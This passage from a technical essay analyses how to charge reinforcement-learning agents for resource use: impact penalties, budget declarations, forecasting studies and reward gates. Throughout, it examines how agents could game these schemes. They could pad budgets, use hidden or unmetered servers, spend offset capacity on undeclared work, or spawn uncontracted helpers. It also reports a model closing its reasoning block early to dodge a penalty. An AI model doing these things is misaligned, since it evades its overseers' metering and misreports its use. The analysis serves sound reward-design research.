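reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state departs from the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. Any departure that the measure registers counts as unlisted, and the size of the task reward determines which departures are worthwhile. An agent that is asked for an omelette still breaks eggs, because it cannot earn the reward otherwise. An agent that could walk around a vase does so, because the detour costs less than the penalty.

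Their measure, relative reachability, looks at what the agent can no longer bring about:

d = average over all states x of max(0, R(baseline; x) − R(current; x))

R(y; x) is how easily the agent could get from state y to state x. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and, with discounting, falls with the number of steps needed. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it reaches its maximum after one irreversible act. Breaking a hundred vases then brings the same penalty as breaking one, and any cap on a default charge has the same weakness.

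For resource use, the designer can read a meter instead of comparing states, since a used GPU minute is a measurable loss. The designer must still choose a baseline, and each option creates its own incentives.

| Baseline | Compares the current state with | Result in the gridworlds | Possible counterpart in resource pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | *Interference*: the agent takes a dish off a sushi belt before a diner can eat it | Stopping other users' jobs to keep the total low |
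| Inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing throughout | *Offsetting*: the agent takes a vase off a belt, collects the reward, and puts it back to fall and break | Using capacity saved by the task for undeclared work |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing at the last step | Neither problem | Charging for a cloud machine at launch, with no credit for shutting it down |

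Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in these gridworlds with 20 random seeds, after choosing the best β for each penalty. They scaled scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour. In the sushi world, the agent could reach its goal equally quickly with or without touching the dish, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent trained with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0, so the penalty caused the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, whereas one trained with the discounted version of relative reachability and the inaction baseline scored 0. These tiny worlds were designed to expose particular faults, although later work applied a related penalty in a larger game, SafeLife.

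Offsetting can easily occur when a penalty uses a resource total. If the task is to stop a runaway job that would otherwise use 100 GPU minutes, stopping it saves 100 minutes relative to inaction. The agent can then use 100 undeclared minutes on something else without exceeding the baseline. A stepwise comparison would catch this, because those minutes would have stayed unused if the agent had done nothing at the steps where it used them.

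But some offsetting is useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the vase against the agent when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Similarly, an agent that rents a cloud machine might be penalized at launch for all the hours the machine would run if nobody intervened, and would then gain nothing by shutting it down. A penalty on the total at the end of the run would reward the shutdown, but would also allow the trick with the runaway job. Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

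Baselines are also hard to compute. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and calculated reachability between all pairs of states, which they say is not tractable beyond gridworlds. A resource baseline is simpler, because a designer can run the machine without the agent and record its idle load. On a shared machine, though, other users' demand varies and may depend on what the agent does. Inaction may also be a poor baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car whose driver does nothing will probably crash. Similarly, if an agent's job is to administer servers, the baseline without it may include outages and runaway jobs, which would give the agent a very large allowance.

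Even with a good baseline, a measure of how much changed does not capture how bad the change was. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for waste by mass. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising the penalty never makes the harmless reaction preferable, and eventually the agent shuts the plant down. A uniform default charge has the same defect. At 0.01 per megabyte, uploading a 1 MB file of passwords is charged 0.01, while uploading 500 MB of harmless test data is charged 5. To correct this, the designer has to judge which undeclared uses are worse, which the default was supposed to make unnecessary.

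### Treating unfamiliar features as possibly bad

Whitelists and impact penalties charge for change. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start instead from the agent's uncertainty about what the designer wants. They treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and assume that the designer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the training environment. Formally,

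P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards and is unrelated to the penalty weight above. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over true rewards from the written reward.

The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* describes a robot that encounters lava, although its designer had only grass and dirt in mind. The robot never encountered lava in training, so the written reward is no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. The robot therefore considers rewards that penalize, ignore or favour lava equally likely.

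A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it if it maximizes its average reward. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, which might be worth −10, 0 or +10. The detour takes six steps. The direct route is worth −4, 6 or 16, with an average of 6, and the detour is always worth 4. A robot that maximizes the average reward therefore crosses the lava, while one that maximizes the worst-case reward takes the detour. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this, such as maximizing the worst-case reward for each state or for a whole trajectory, or comparing each state's reward with that of some reference features.

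This reasoning supports a high default charge. Suppose an undeclared server minute costs 0.01 in nine cases out of ten and 0.50 in the tenth, when it delays something important. The average cost is about 0.06, but a risk-averse designer who cannot tell the cases apart would charge 0.50. The weakness is that the charge depends on which worst case the designer chooses. A designer who can imagine a catastrophe behind every undeclared minute will set a charge that exceeds the value of any useful work.

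In this approach, an unlisted feature is one whose value the training environment left open, and it does not need a name. In the harder of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' test worlds, the designer never builds a lava detector, and each type of terrain produces a different pattern of raw sensor readings. The agent still avoids lava because lava's readings are unlike those from training. This approach relies on the agent observing the difference, whereas a default charge depends on what the training system observes. That could be an advantage for resource use, since an agent that calls an unmetered server has a record of the call in its own context. However, default-deny pricing only changes the reward, and does not give a language model a way to infer what its designer meant or to plan for the worst case.

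Krakovna and colleagues identify a further obstacle, which is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is correct for the training environment. The lava example therefore fits a resource that first appears after training, such as a new tool, but not a shared server that the designer forgot and that agents could use throughout training. If the written reward leads agents to use that server heavily, they infer that the designer approved of heavy use and become more confident that the server is free.

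## Declaring resources before the work starts

With whitelists and baselines, a designer or a simulator sets what counts as ordinary. Under default-deny pricing, the agent sets this itself when it declares its budget. The declaration is useful only if agents can forecast their needs reasonably well and gain little by misstating them.

### What a declaration contains

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a detailed format for such a statement. The contract has seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

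| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Inputs the agent will accept | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
| O | Required output and its minimum quality | A review that correctly identifies 80% of the issues |
| S | Skills and tools the agent may use | Running tests |
| R | A budget for each resource | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 5 dollars |
| T | Start time and maximum duration | One hour from activation |
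| Φ | Weighted conditions for success | All items processed |
| Ψ | Events that end the contract regardless | Any budget exhausted, time expired, user cancels |

Each budget is a separate limit. An agent that has used its 50 outside calls must stop, even if most of its tokens are left, because it cannot trade one resource for another under the contract.

The skill list S is default-deny, so an agent with a contract for data analysis may not call a payment service even if it could reach one. The resource list R, however, is default-allow because it limits only the resources it names. A contract that lists tokens and outside calls but omits GPU minutes leaves GPU minutes unlimited. Default-deny pricing would charge the agent the higher price P for each GPU minute.

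In most cases whoever assigns the work writes the contract, so R is closer to an imposed limit than to a declaration. The agent's estimate is used in one variant, where several agents request budgets and a coordinator divides the total. Ye and Tan have the coordinator cap these requests to prevent over-claiming.

Many agents can start other agents and delegate work to them. If each helper got a fresh budget, an agent could stay within its own declaration by passing the expensive steps to helpers. Ye and Tan prevent this by requiring that, for every resource, the budgets an agent hands out add up to no more than its own. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10% in reserve and split the rest among three helpers in the ratio 3:2:1, giving them 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first helper delegates in turn, its helpers' budgets come out of its 45,000, so the total at any level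 of delegation cannot exceed the original 100,000.

The rule limits budgets more strictly than it limits actual use. The software receives the token count for a model call only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but not shorten the current one. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. The rule also covers only helpers that the agent creates through the contract software. If an agent opens an account with an outside service and starts a second agent there, that second agent has no contract and its use is not metered.

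### The best declaration for the agent

As in the earlier worked run, the agent pays c for every declared unit, used or not, and P for every unit beyond the declaration. Its use u is uncertain when it declares. The average charge is

c × d + P × average of max(0, u − d)

Declaring one more unit adds c for certain. It saves P if the agent turns out to need that unit, which happens with probability Pr(u > d). The extra unit is worth declaring as long as P × Pr(u > d) is greater than c, so the best declaration is the point where

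Pr(u > d) = c/P

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing the day's demand. With c = 0.01 and P = 0.05, the ratio c/P is 0.2, so the agent should declare the amount it has a 20% chance of exceeding, which is the 80th percentile of its expected use.

Suppose a task takes 8 searches with probability 30%, 10 with 30%, 12 with 25%, 16 with 10% and 30 with 5%. The average is 11.5 searches.

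| Declared searches | Chance of needing more | Charge for the declaration | Average default charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 0.08 | 0.175 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| 12 | 15% | 0.12 | 0.065 | 0.185 |
| 16 | 5% | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.195 |
| 30 | 0% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 |

The agent does best by declaring 12. It can learn this without being given the formula if it tries enough different declarations, because training reinforces the ones that lead to lower charges.

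The same reasoning applies to whether the agent declares a resource at all. It gains by declaring one unit of a tool only if the chance of needing it is above c/P. At these prices, the agent leaves out any tool it has less than a 20% chance of needing, and pays the default charge when it does need one. An honest agent will therefore use some resources it didn't declare, and a designer who investigates every case will mostly find rarely needed tools and hard tasks.

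*Padding* means declaring more than one expects to need in order to avoid the default charge. Raising P encourages padding. In the example, the best declaration rises from 12 searches to 16 at P = 0.10 and to 30 at P = 0.25, more than two and a half times the average use. A designer who raises the default charge to deter hidden use will therefore also get larger declarations, which are less informative about what the agent plans to do.

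Padding also creates room for misuse. An agent that declares 30 searches and needs 10 can use the other 20 for anything without incurring the default charge. It also has no reason to save them, since it is charged for all 30 either way. But padding does not hide use that no log can attribute, because the residual is calculated from the coarse meter and the logs, not the declaration.

Charging only for actual use would let an agent pad its declaration without limit for free. A compromise is to charge c for each unit used and a smaller fee, h, for each unit declared but unused. The agent then does best to declare an amount that it has a probability of h/(P − c + h) of exceeding. If h is 0.002, the agent declares roughly the 95th percentile, and as h falls to zero the declaration grows without limit. Ye and Tan's contracts return an agent's unused budget to a shared pool for reuse but don't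 charge the agent for claiming it, which is why the coordinator's cap is needed.

### Training a model to set its own budget

*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained models to declare a token budget and keep to it. Before solving a mathematics problem, the model writes down how many tokens its solution will take. Tokens are the only resource and the meter counts all of them, so the experiment tests declaration in a setting with no unmeasured use.

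A response in the wrong format scores −1. Otherwise the reward has two terms. One subtracts 0.4 if the declared budget b exceeds a maximum, which is the length of the answer the original model gave to the same problem before training. If the original model got the problem wrong, there is no maximum. The other term depends on whether the answer is correct and how its length, ℓ, compares with b:

score = low + (high − low) × ½ × (1 + cos(π × |ℓ − target| / 2αb))

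For a correct answer, low is 0.5, high is 1 and the target is (1 − α)b. For a wrong answer, low is −0.5, high is 0 and the target is (1 + α)b, which encourages the model to reason longer on problems it fails. If ℓ differs from b by more than the fraction α, the score drops to low. With these values, a correct answer with the worst possible budgeting scores 0.1, above the best wrong answer at 0.

This formula rewards inflated declarations. Take α = 0.5 and a correct answer of 500 tokens. If the model declares 500, it scores 0.75. If it declares 1,000, the answer is exactly at the target and scores 1. Li and colleagues observed this in training with a loose, fixed α. The model first learned to match its declarations to the length of its answers and later began to inflate the declarations. The 0.4 penalty did little to prevent this, because trained answers were much shorter than the original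 ones, and a model could often double its declaration without reaching the maximum.

To fix this, they tightened α steadily from 6.0 to 0.1 during training. At first the model can use up to seven times its declared budget and stay inside the band, so it can learn to solve problems before it has to budget precisely. By the end, the declared length that earns the most reward is only 11% longer than the actual answer. Holding α at 0.2 throughout training made answers even shorter but lowered accuracy, from 21.1% to 10.0% on the hardest benchmark.

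The table gives the share of problems solved and the average number of tokens used on grade-school problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH500) and a selective high-school contest (AIME 2025).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.5 billion parameters | 73.1%, 2,865 | 74.9%, 5,327 | 22.2%, 14,444 |
| Trained without the budget terms | 84.6%, 1,258 | 76.3%, 3,123 | 20.0%, 11,095 |
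| SelfBudgeter | 84.1%, 1,232 | 78.5%, 2,327 | 21.1%, 4,288 |
| Original, 7 billion parameters | 87.1%, 1,918 | 86.7%, 5,387 | 28.9%, 22,159 |
| SelfBudgeter | 90.3%, 991 | 86.9%, 2,667 | 30.0%, 12,242 |

Comparing SelfBudgeter only with the original model overstates the effect of declaring a budget. On GSM8K, training for format and correctness alone produced almost the same accuracy and answer length as SelfBudgeter. On AIME, however, the budget terms cut answers from about 11,000 tokens to 4,300 with no loss of accuracy, although the test has so few problems that a percentage point of accuracy is about one answer.

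A different version of the model kept to its budget best. Its answers fell within 50% of the declared length on 97.7% of GSM8K problems and 95.8% of MATH problems, but it solved only 63.5% of the MATH problems. A version that started from harder examples solved 74.2% and stayed within the same margin 78.4% of the time. Small models can learn to declare a budget and roughly keep to it, at least when the task is to write a single piece of text without interruption from an outside system.

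*SelfBudgeter* penalizes an answer outside the band equally whether it is too long or too short. An asymmetric penalty is closer to default-deny pricing, and Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, used one. Here the user sets the budget B, and the model receives a reminder after each eighth of it. The part of the reward that depends on length is

max(0, 1 − γ × ((B − length)/B)²)

where γ is 1 for answers within the budget and 16 for answers beyond it. An answer 10% too short scores 0.99, while one 10% too long scores 0.84, and at 25% over budget the score reaches zero. After training on budgets that shrank in stages from 6,000 tokens to 2,000, the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished within a 2,000-token budget on 86.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 47.0% after the 6,000-token stage alone. The formula also pays the model to use up its allowance, since an answer at half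 the budget scores 0.75 and one at the full budget scores 1. Wen and colleagues partly counteract this with example answers that stop before the budget runs out.

### How well agents forecast their use

Forecasting its own resource use is harder for an agent that searches, runs code and reacts to the results than for a model that writes a single answer. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests for the solutions. Eight models each attempted every problem four times. Separately, each model inspected the code, with the option of running commands, and then estimated how many tokens it would need to fix the problem, without attempting the fix.

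The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the estimates account for about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to guess too low, particularly for input tokens, where the estimates hardly rose even as actual use ran into the millions. Human experts' ratings of how long a developer would need were only weakly related to the tokens an agent used, so asking an expert would not help much either.

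Input tokens are hard to forecast because an agent sends its accumulated text to the model again with every call. If one stage of a run adds g tokens to that text and n calls follow, those calls take n × g extra input tokens (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, *TokenCast*, 2026). Opening a 5,000-token file with 20 calls to go therefore adds 100,000 tokens to the total. To predict the total, an agent has to know which files it will open and how many calls will follow each one. In a long task, the agent's own reading determines most of the input. Ye and Tan instead treat input tokens as largely fixed by the task and count only reasoning and output as under the agent's control, which may suit a short task.

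Forecasting also uses resources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as much on its estimate as on the task, GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as much, and two older Claude models used more than twice as much. A designer has to decide how to charge for this work, because it happens before the agent has declared anything. Charging P for it would push agents to declare without looking around first, while leaving it free would encourage them to do part of the task before declaring.

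Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked models for ranges instead of single figures. They recorded complete runs without a budget, then replayed each run to the same model and asked after every turn how much more it would need. The model could give a lower and an upper bound or say that it could no longer succeed. They tested five models in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a search task, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse with budgets for money, time and space. In all 20 combinations, models underestimated what remained more often than they overestimated it. How well a model did the task only weakly predicted how well it forecast, and within an environment weaker models tended to be more optimistic.

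Training helped more on some tasks than others. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model gave ranges on Sokoban that contained the true figure 10.5% of the time. After training on examples and then by reinforcement learning, this rose to 47%. The same method reached 57% on the search task and 78.5% on warehouse costs, but 0% on SWE-bench. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed because the model either declared every task impossible or produced invalid answers. When the examples had ranges 1,000 tokens wide, the model's ranges contained the true figure more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%. Such wide ranges are another form of padding, because they let a model be right nearly always without estimating precisely.

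Under default-deny pricing, consistently low estimates are a smaller problem than estimates that correlate only weakly with actual use. An agent that always underestimates by half is repeatedly charged P, and training can correct this by doubling its declarations. Scaling the declarations doesn't fix a weak correlation, because an agent that can't tell a task that needs many resources from one that needs few has to declare a large budget for both, and it is charged for the unused part on the smaller task.

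Some of the uncertainty would remain even with a perfect understanding of the task. In Bai and colleagues' data, the longest of a model's four attempts at a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured this variation more closely with 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench tasks, repeating every combination of task description and reasoning effort 15 times. Typically, about two thirds of identical runs fell within a factor of 1.34 of the median run. None of the descriptions changed this spread, although cutting a full specification to a brief user story raised the average cost by 30%.

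The table applies the earlier prices, c = 0.01 and P = 0.05, to spreads of different sizes. The assumptions are that use follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the agent knows this distribution and declares its 80th percentile.

| Spread of actual use | Best declaration, relative to the median | Average charge, relative to perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|
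| × 1.34 | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| × 2 | 1.79 | 2.2 |
| × 3 | 2.52 | 3.0 |

Even in the best case, where resource use varies only between identical runs, an honest agent is charged 46% more than it would be if it knew its use in advance. An agent with a spread of three is charged triple. The default charge therefore acts partly as a tax on unpredictable work, whether or not that work uses a hidden channel.

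A trial run greatly reduces the uncertainty in a cost forecast. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from the other four, the typical error was 161%. It fell to 36% after one 11-cent run of the new task and to 25% after ten runs. Even with one trial run, he had to multiply the forecast by 1.9 to cover the average cost in 90% of the settings he tested, and that margin does not include the variation between identical runs. These figures are a rough guide because they come from five tasks and one model.

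Reinforcement learning often supplies such trial runs already, since many algorithms run the same task several times and compare the results. A training system could use the other runs to judge whether a declaration was reasonable, much as SelfBudgeter caps the declaration at the original model's answer length. This would limit padding without relying on the agent's forecast. But it would also penalize an agent that had a good reason to take an unusual route, and it would not detect padding if every run in the group padded its use.

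### Amending a declaration

An amendment is a new declaration the agent makes during a run, before it uses the additional amount. Suppose an agent declares 10 searches, then finds after the fifth that the archive it relied on has closed and it now needs 20 in total. Without amendments, it must either pay 0.50 in default charges for the extra 10 or give up. If it can amend at the ordinary price, it pays 0.10. The same applies to a tool the agent had no reason to expect to need.

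Ouyang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that amendments would contain better information than the original declaration. They tested a small statistical model that tracks an agent's progress and forecasts its resource use on 11,712 recorded runs of six models. Before a run began, the forecaster's average error was 2% higher than that of the best competing method. After calls had finished and it had updated its forecast of the remaining use, its error was 28% lower than the best competitor's. Agents' own forecasts also improved with updates. Their 90% ranges contained the true figure 52.7% of the time at the start and 77.0% after updates. In a replay of recorded runs, stopping rules based on the updated forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs reach their end. The replay did not check whether those runs had solved their tasks.

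However, if the agent may amend its declaration at any time for the ordinary price c, its best plan is to declare nothing at the start and amend just before each use. It then pays c × u, exactly as under an ordinary cost term, and P never applies. The declaration no longer commits the agent to anything, though the designer still gets a record of what the agent said it was about to use, which has some value if the agent names a server that no one had thought to meter.

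An amendment price, m, between c and P avoids this. An attentive agent now weighs c against m when it first declares, so its best declaration, d, satisfies Pr(u > d) = c/m. With m = 0.02, d is the median of u instead of the 80th percentile. In the earlier search example, the agent declares 10 searches instead of 12, and its average charge falls from 0.185 to 0.142. It pads less because it can amend its declaration and be charged m instead of P for unexpected use. The designer can also raise P without causing more padding, since P now applies only to use that the agent neither declared nor announced in time.

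This works only if the agent knows about the extra use before it happens. It can count searches in advance, but it cannot know how many tokens a model call will use until the call ends, so it would have to request a maximum before each call. The designer also has to decide where the extra budget comes from. Under Ye and Tan's rule, it must come out of the parent's total, either from the reserve of 10–15% or from what other agents have left over. If the helper with 45,000 tokens finishes after using 30,000, the other 15,000 join the 10,000 in reserve, and a second helper can draw on 25,000. Agents that overrun then use what other agents saved, and if returning budget earns nothing, each agent has a reason to keep its surplus until the end.

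The optimism that Lin and colleagues found is another difficulty. In runs that eventually failed, models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. An agent like that would keep buying amendments for a task it cannot finish. The charge discourages this only if the agent connects it with the failure, and during the run the agent expects to succeed. Lin and colleagues also tested ending a run as soon as the model called the task impossible, which saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A designer could combine this rule with the charge by requiring a new forecast with every request for more budget and stopping the run if the agent no longer expects to succeed. No published experiment appears to have trained agents this way, and an agent that gains by continuing would have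 a reason to overstate its chances in that forecast as well.

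## Rewarding only work done within the declared budget

A run that goes beyond its declaration may still solve the task, and the designer then has to decide what that solution is worth. The default charge reduces its value. A *reward gate* removes it altogether:

reward = G × S − Σ c·d

S is the task score, Σ c·d is the ordinary charge for the declared budget, and G is 1 if the run used only what the agent declared and 0 otherwise. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives nearly the same formula for a tool-call budget that the agent does not set. An answer receives its quality score if the calls cost no more than the budget, and zero otherwise.

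### Four rules for undeclared use

A designer can treat a run with undeclared use in at least four ways. A *price* subtracts an amount from the run's score, as the default charge does. A *gate* sets the score to zero. A *cutoff* ends the run at the budget limit or blocks any action that would exceed it. *Exclusion* lets the run finish but leaves it out of the training update.

| Rule | Effect on training | What the system must detect |
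|---|---|---|
| Price | Discourages undeclared use if the price is high enough | How much the agent used, by the end of the run |
| Gate | Discourages it if another run at the same task succeeds honestly | Whether there was any, by the end of the run |
| Cutoff | Gives the agent practice within the limit, but none beyond it | Each use, before or as it happens |
| Exclusion | Stops reinforcing undeclared use, without discouraging it | Whether there was any, before the update |

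Measurement error does far more damage under a gate than under a price. In the earlier network example, a 1 MB misreading lowers the reward by 0.01 under a price, but under a gate it can remove an honest agent's entire reward. With that meter, a gate that closes on any positive residual would give zero reward to half of all honest runs, and a 10 MB tolerance band would reduce this to 2%. Gates therefore suit resources that a log can count exactly, such as tool calls. A cutoff cannot use a residual calculated after the run, and works only where the agent's requests pass through software that can refuse them.

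*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reduces the reward gradually around a token budget. It multiplies accuracy by a factor that falls linearly from 1, slightly below the budget, to 0, the same distance above it. With a margin of 10% and a budget of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 1 at 900 tokens, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0 at 1,100, so a small misreading removes only part of the reward. Letting the factor fall below zero brought no benefit. An early version penalized only tokens in the reasoning block, and the model learned to avoid the penalty by closing the block early. The final version counts the whole response.

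### A group of eight runs

Many training algorithms, including the one Lamb and colleagues used, compare a group of runs at the same task. A run's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes a run's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose one of eight runs succeeds within its declared budget, two succeed with undeclared use, and five fail within budget. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Assume that the training system detects all undeclared use, and that all eight runs declare the same budget, so the ordinary charge cancels out.

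| Rule | Honest success | Each undeclared success | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Price of 0.5 | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Price of 0.9 | +0.85 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Gate | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Cutoff before the task is done | +0.875 | −0.125, up to the cutoff | −0.125 |
| Exclusion | +0.833 | None | −0.167 |
| Score of −1 for undeclared use | +1.125 | −0.875 | +0.125 |

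With no charge, the average reward is 0.375, and training reinforces the undeclared successes as strongly as the honest success. Under a gate, the average falls to 0.125, and only the honest success is above it. Exclusion removes two runs and compares only the other six. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also treats dropping flagged runs as a weaker training signal than penalizing them, though its monitors checked for exploited scoring flaws, not resource use.

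A price p leaves each undeclared success with a score of 1 − p. The average is then (3 − 2p)/8, and the advantage of an undeclared success is

(1 − p) − (3 − 2p)/8 = (5 − 6p)/8

This stays positive for any price below 5/6, or about 0.83. A price of 0.5 halves the reward for undeclared success, but training still makes undeclared use more likely.

The break-even price depends on how often honest attempts succeed. One of the six honest runs succeeded, so an honest attempt receives an average reward of 1/6, while the undeclared route receives 1 − p every time. The undeclared route therefore has the higher average reward until p reaches 5/6. If three of the six honest runs had succeeded, a price of 0.5 would have been enough. The price has to be highest on the hardest tasks, where an agent also has the most to gain from an undeclared resource, and early in training, before the agent has learned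 to succeed without one.

Ordinary efficiency charges are well below this level. *RetroAgent* deducts at most 0.6 for excess calls and depth combined, while a full success and a failure are 2 points apart. In a group with one success that has no deduction, two successes with the maximum deduction and five failures, the two wasteful runs still have an advantage of +0.8. That is reasonable if the extra calls are permitted, but a charge this small would not deter an agent from using a server it was supposed to leave alone.

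Some versions of the algorithm also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which Lamb and colleagues did not do. This division can make the size of a charge irrelevant, though it does not change which runs are above average. If all eight runs succeed and one incurs a charge, that run's advantage is roughly −2.6 whether the charge was 0.02 or 0.5, so a 2 MB meter error would count as heavily as a large undeclared job.

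If undeclared use scores −1, below failure, the group's average drops to −0.125. The five failures that stayed within budget are then above average, so training reinforces them too. The penalty can also make giving up the better choice. Suppose an agent can stop now for a score of 0, or continue with a 30% chance of succeeding within budget and a 40% chance of going over. Under a gate, continuing scores 0.3 on average, but if going over scores −1, the average is −0.1, which is worse than stopping.

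*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same incentive in a controller that decides how long a reasoning model should work. The paper's reward therefore also penalizes a wrong answer that leaves much of the budget unused.

### When no honest run succeeds

On a hard task, a gate may have no success without undeclared use to reinforce. If two runs succeed with undeclared use and the other six fail, the gate scores all eight at 0. Every advantage is 0, so the group has no effect on the model. Excluding the two runs has the same result, because the remaining six all failed and score equally. With any price below 1, the two successes still score above average, so training on this group makes undeclared use more likely. Scoring them at −1 discourages undeclared use by giving each an advantage of −0.75, but it also gives each of the six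 failures an advantage of +0.25.

If honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, only about a third of groups of eight contain an honest success. At a 1% success rate, one group in thirteen does. Doubling the group to sixteen runs raises the share to 56% at the 5% rate, but also doubles the computing needed. A designer could instead start with easier tasks, or add a known honest solution to each group, as Ye, Yao and colleagues did to stop their agents giving up on tools. With one such solution added, the nine rewards average 0.11, and the gate again discourages the two undeclared successes.

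Lamb and colleagues give a reason not to discard over-budget runs: they can show how to solve a task that the agent rarely solves within budget. This reason applies if the agent used too much of a permitted resource. An agent that needed 14 searches instead of 10 has found a solution that it may later reach with fewer. If the solution depended on a hidden server, however, the agent mainly learns to use the server. A designer could therefore penalize exceeding a declared amount and keep the gate for resources the agent did not declare.

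Gating every overrun would also increase padding. In the earlier search example, where each search over budget carried a charge of 0.05, the agent did best to declare 12 searches. Suppose instead that a run over budget loses its whole reward of 1, and that the agent always succeeds once it has made the searches it needs. Declaring 12 then reduces the average reward by 0.27, from a charge of 0.12 and a 15% chance of losing the reward. Declaring 16 reduces it by 0.21, from a charge of 0.16 and a 5% chance of losing the reward, and is the best choice. One run in twenty then earns nothing because its task needs more than 16 searches.

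### Results from training under a gate

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* calls it impractical to train directly on the gated reward, because an agent can fill in a tool call in so many ways that searching for good sequences and working out which calls deserve credit takes too much computation. Its proposed system plans calls while the agent is in use and does not change the model's weights. Lamb and colleagues have since trained agents with a gated reward and got good results, but only for metered use and with budgets that the agents did not set.

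The table compares four of their rewards across eight experiments. The shortfall is again in percentage points below the best result at each budget.

| Treatment of a run over budget | Average shortfall | Within 2 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 0 (gate) | 3.3 | 39.8% of budgets |
| A success loses value as the overspend grows | 4.3 | 22.9% |
| Scores −1 | 6.0 | 26.0% |
| Ends at the limit (cutoff) | 7.6 | 20.5% |

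Neither the gate nor the cutoff rewards a run that succeeds after exceeding its budget, but only the gate keeps the actions after the limit in training. If another run in the group succeeds within budget, the overspending run gets a negative advantage under the gate, which applies to all its actions, including those after the limit. Lamb and colleagues take the comparison as support for keeping those later actions. The gap of more than four points between gate and cutoff is harder to dismiss than the small differences between some of their other methods.

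The cutoff stops an agent on a real shared server from running past its limit and taking time from other users, an advantage that the table does not capture. A zero reward afterwards does not give that time back. In simulated apps, a run that continues past its limit uses up only computing time.

Like a capped charge, a gate adds no further penalty once an agent crosses the limit. Even so, when agents trained under the gate in these experiments went over budget, they did so by comparatively little. The score of −1 generally led to the highest share of runs within budget but fewer solved tasks. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the stronger penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit.

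A budget on one resource also changed how agents used another. When Lamb and colleagues limited the number of turns, the larger model learned to make more tool calls per turn. With a limit of ten turns, agents trained under the gate made about 1.9 calls per turn, compared with about one for agents trained on task success alone. The prompt encouraged this, and it was a sensible response to the budget. But the budget in those runs didn't count tool calls, so the agents were saving turns by making heavier use of a resource that went uncounted.

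### A hard limit and a soft price

The blood-sugar controller in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, mentioned earlier for its failed fixed penalty, also shows how a cutoff compares with a small penalty. Every five minutes of a simulated day, the controller, called MINT, decides whether to give one virtual teenage patient fast-acting insulin, slow-acting insulin or neither. MINT is not a language model. In the standard version, the software blocks any intervention beyond a budget of 40. The other version replaces this block with a penalty weighted at 0.1 and hides the budget from MINT.

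| | Hard limit | Soft price |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per day | 40.0 | 82.6 |
| Time with blood sugar in the target range | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| Insulin delivered, in units | 4.42 | 5.18 |
| Total reward | −28.27 | −28.99 |

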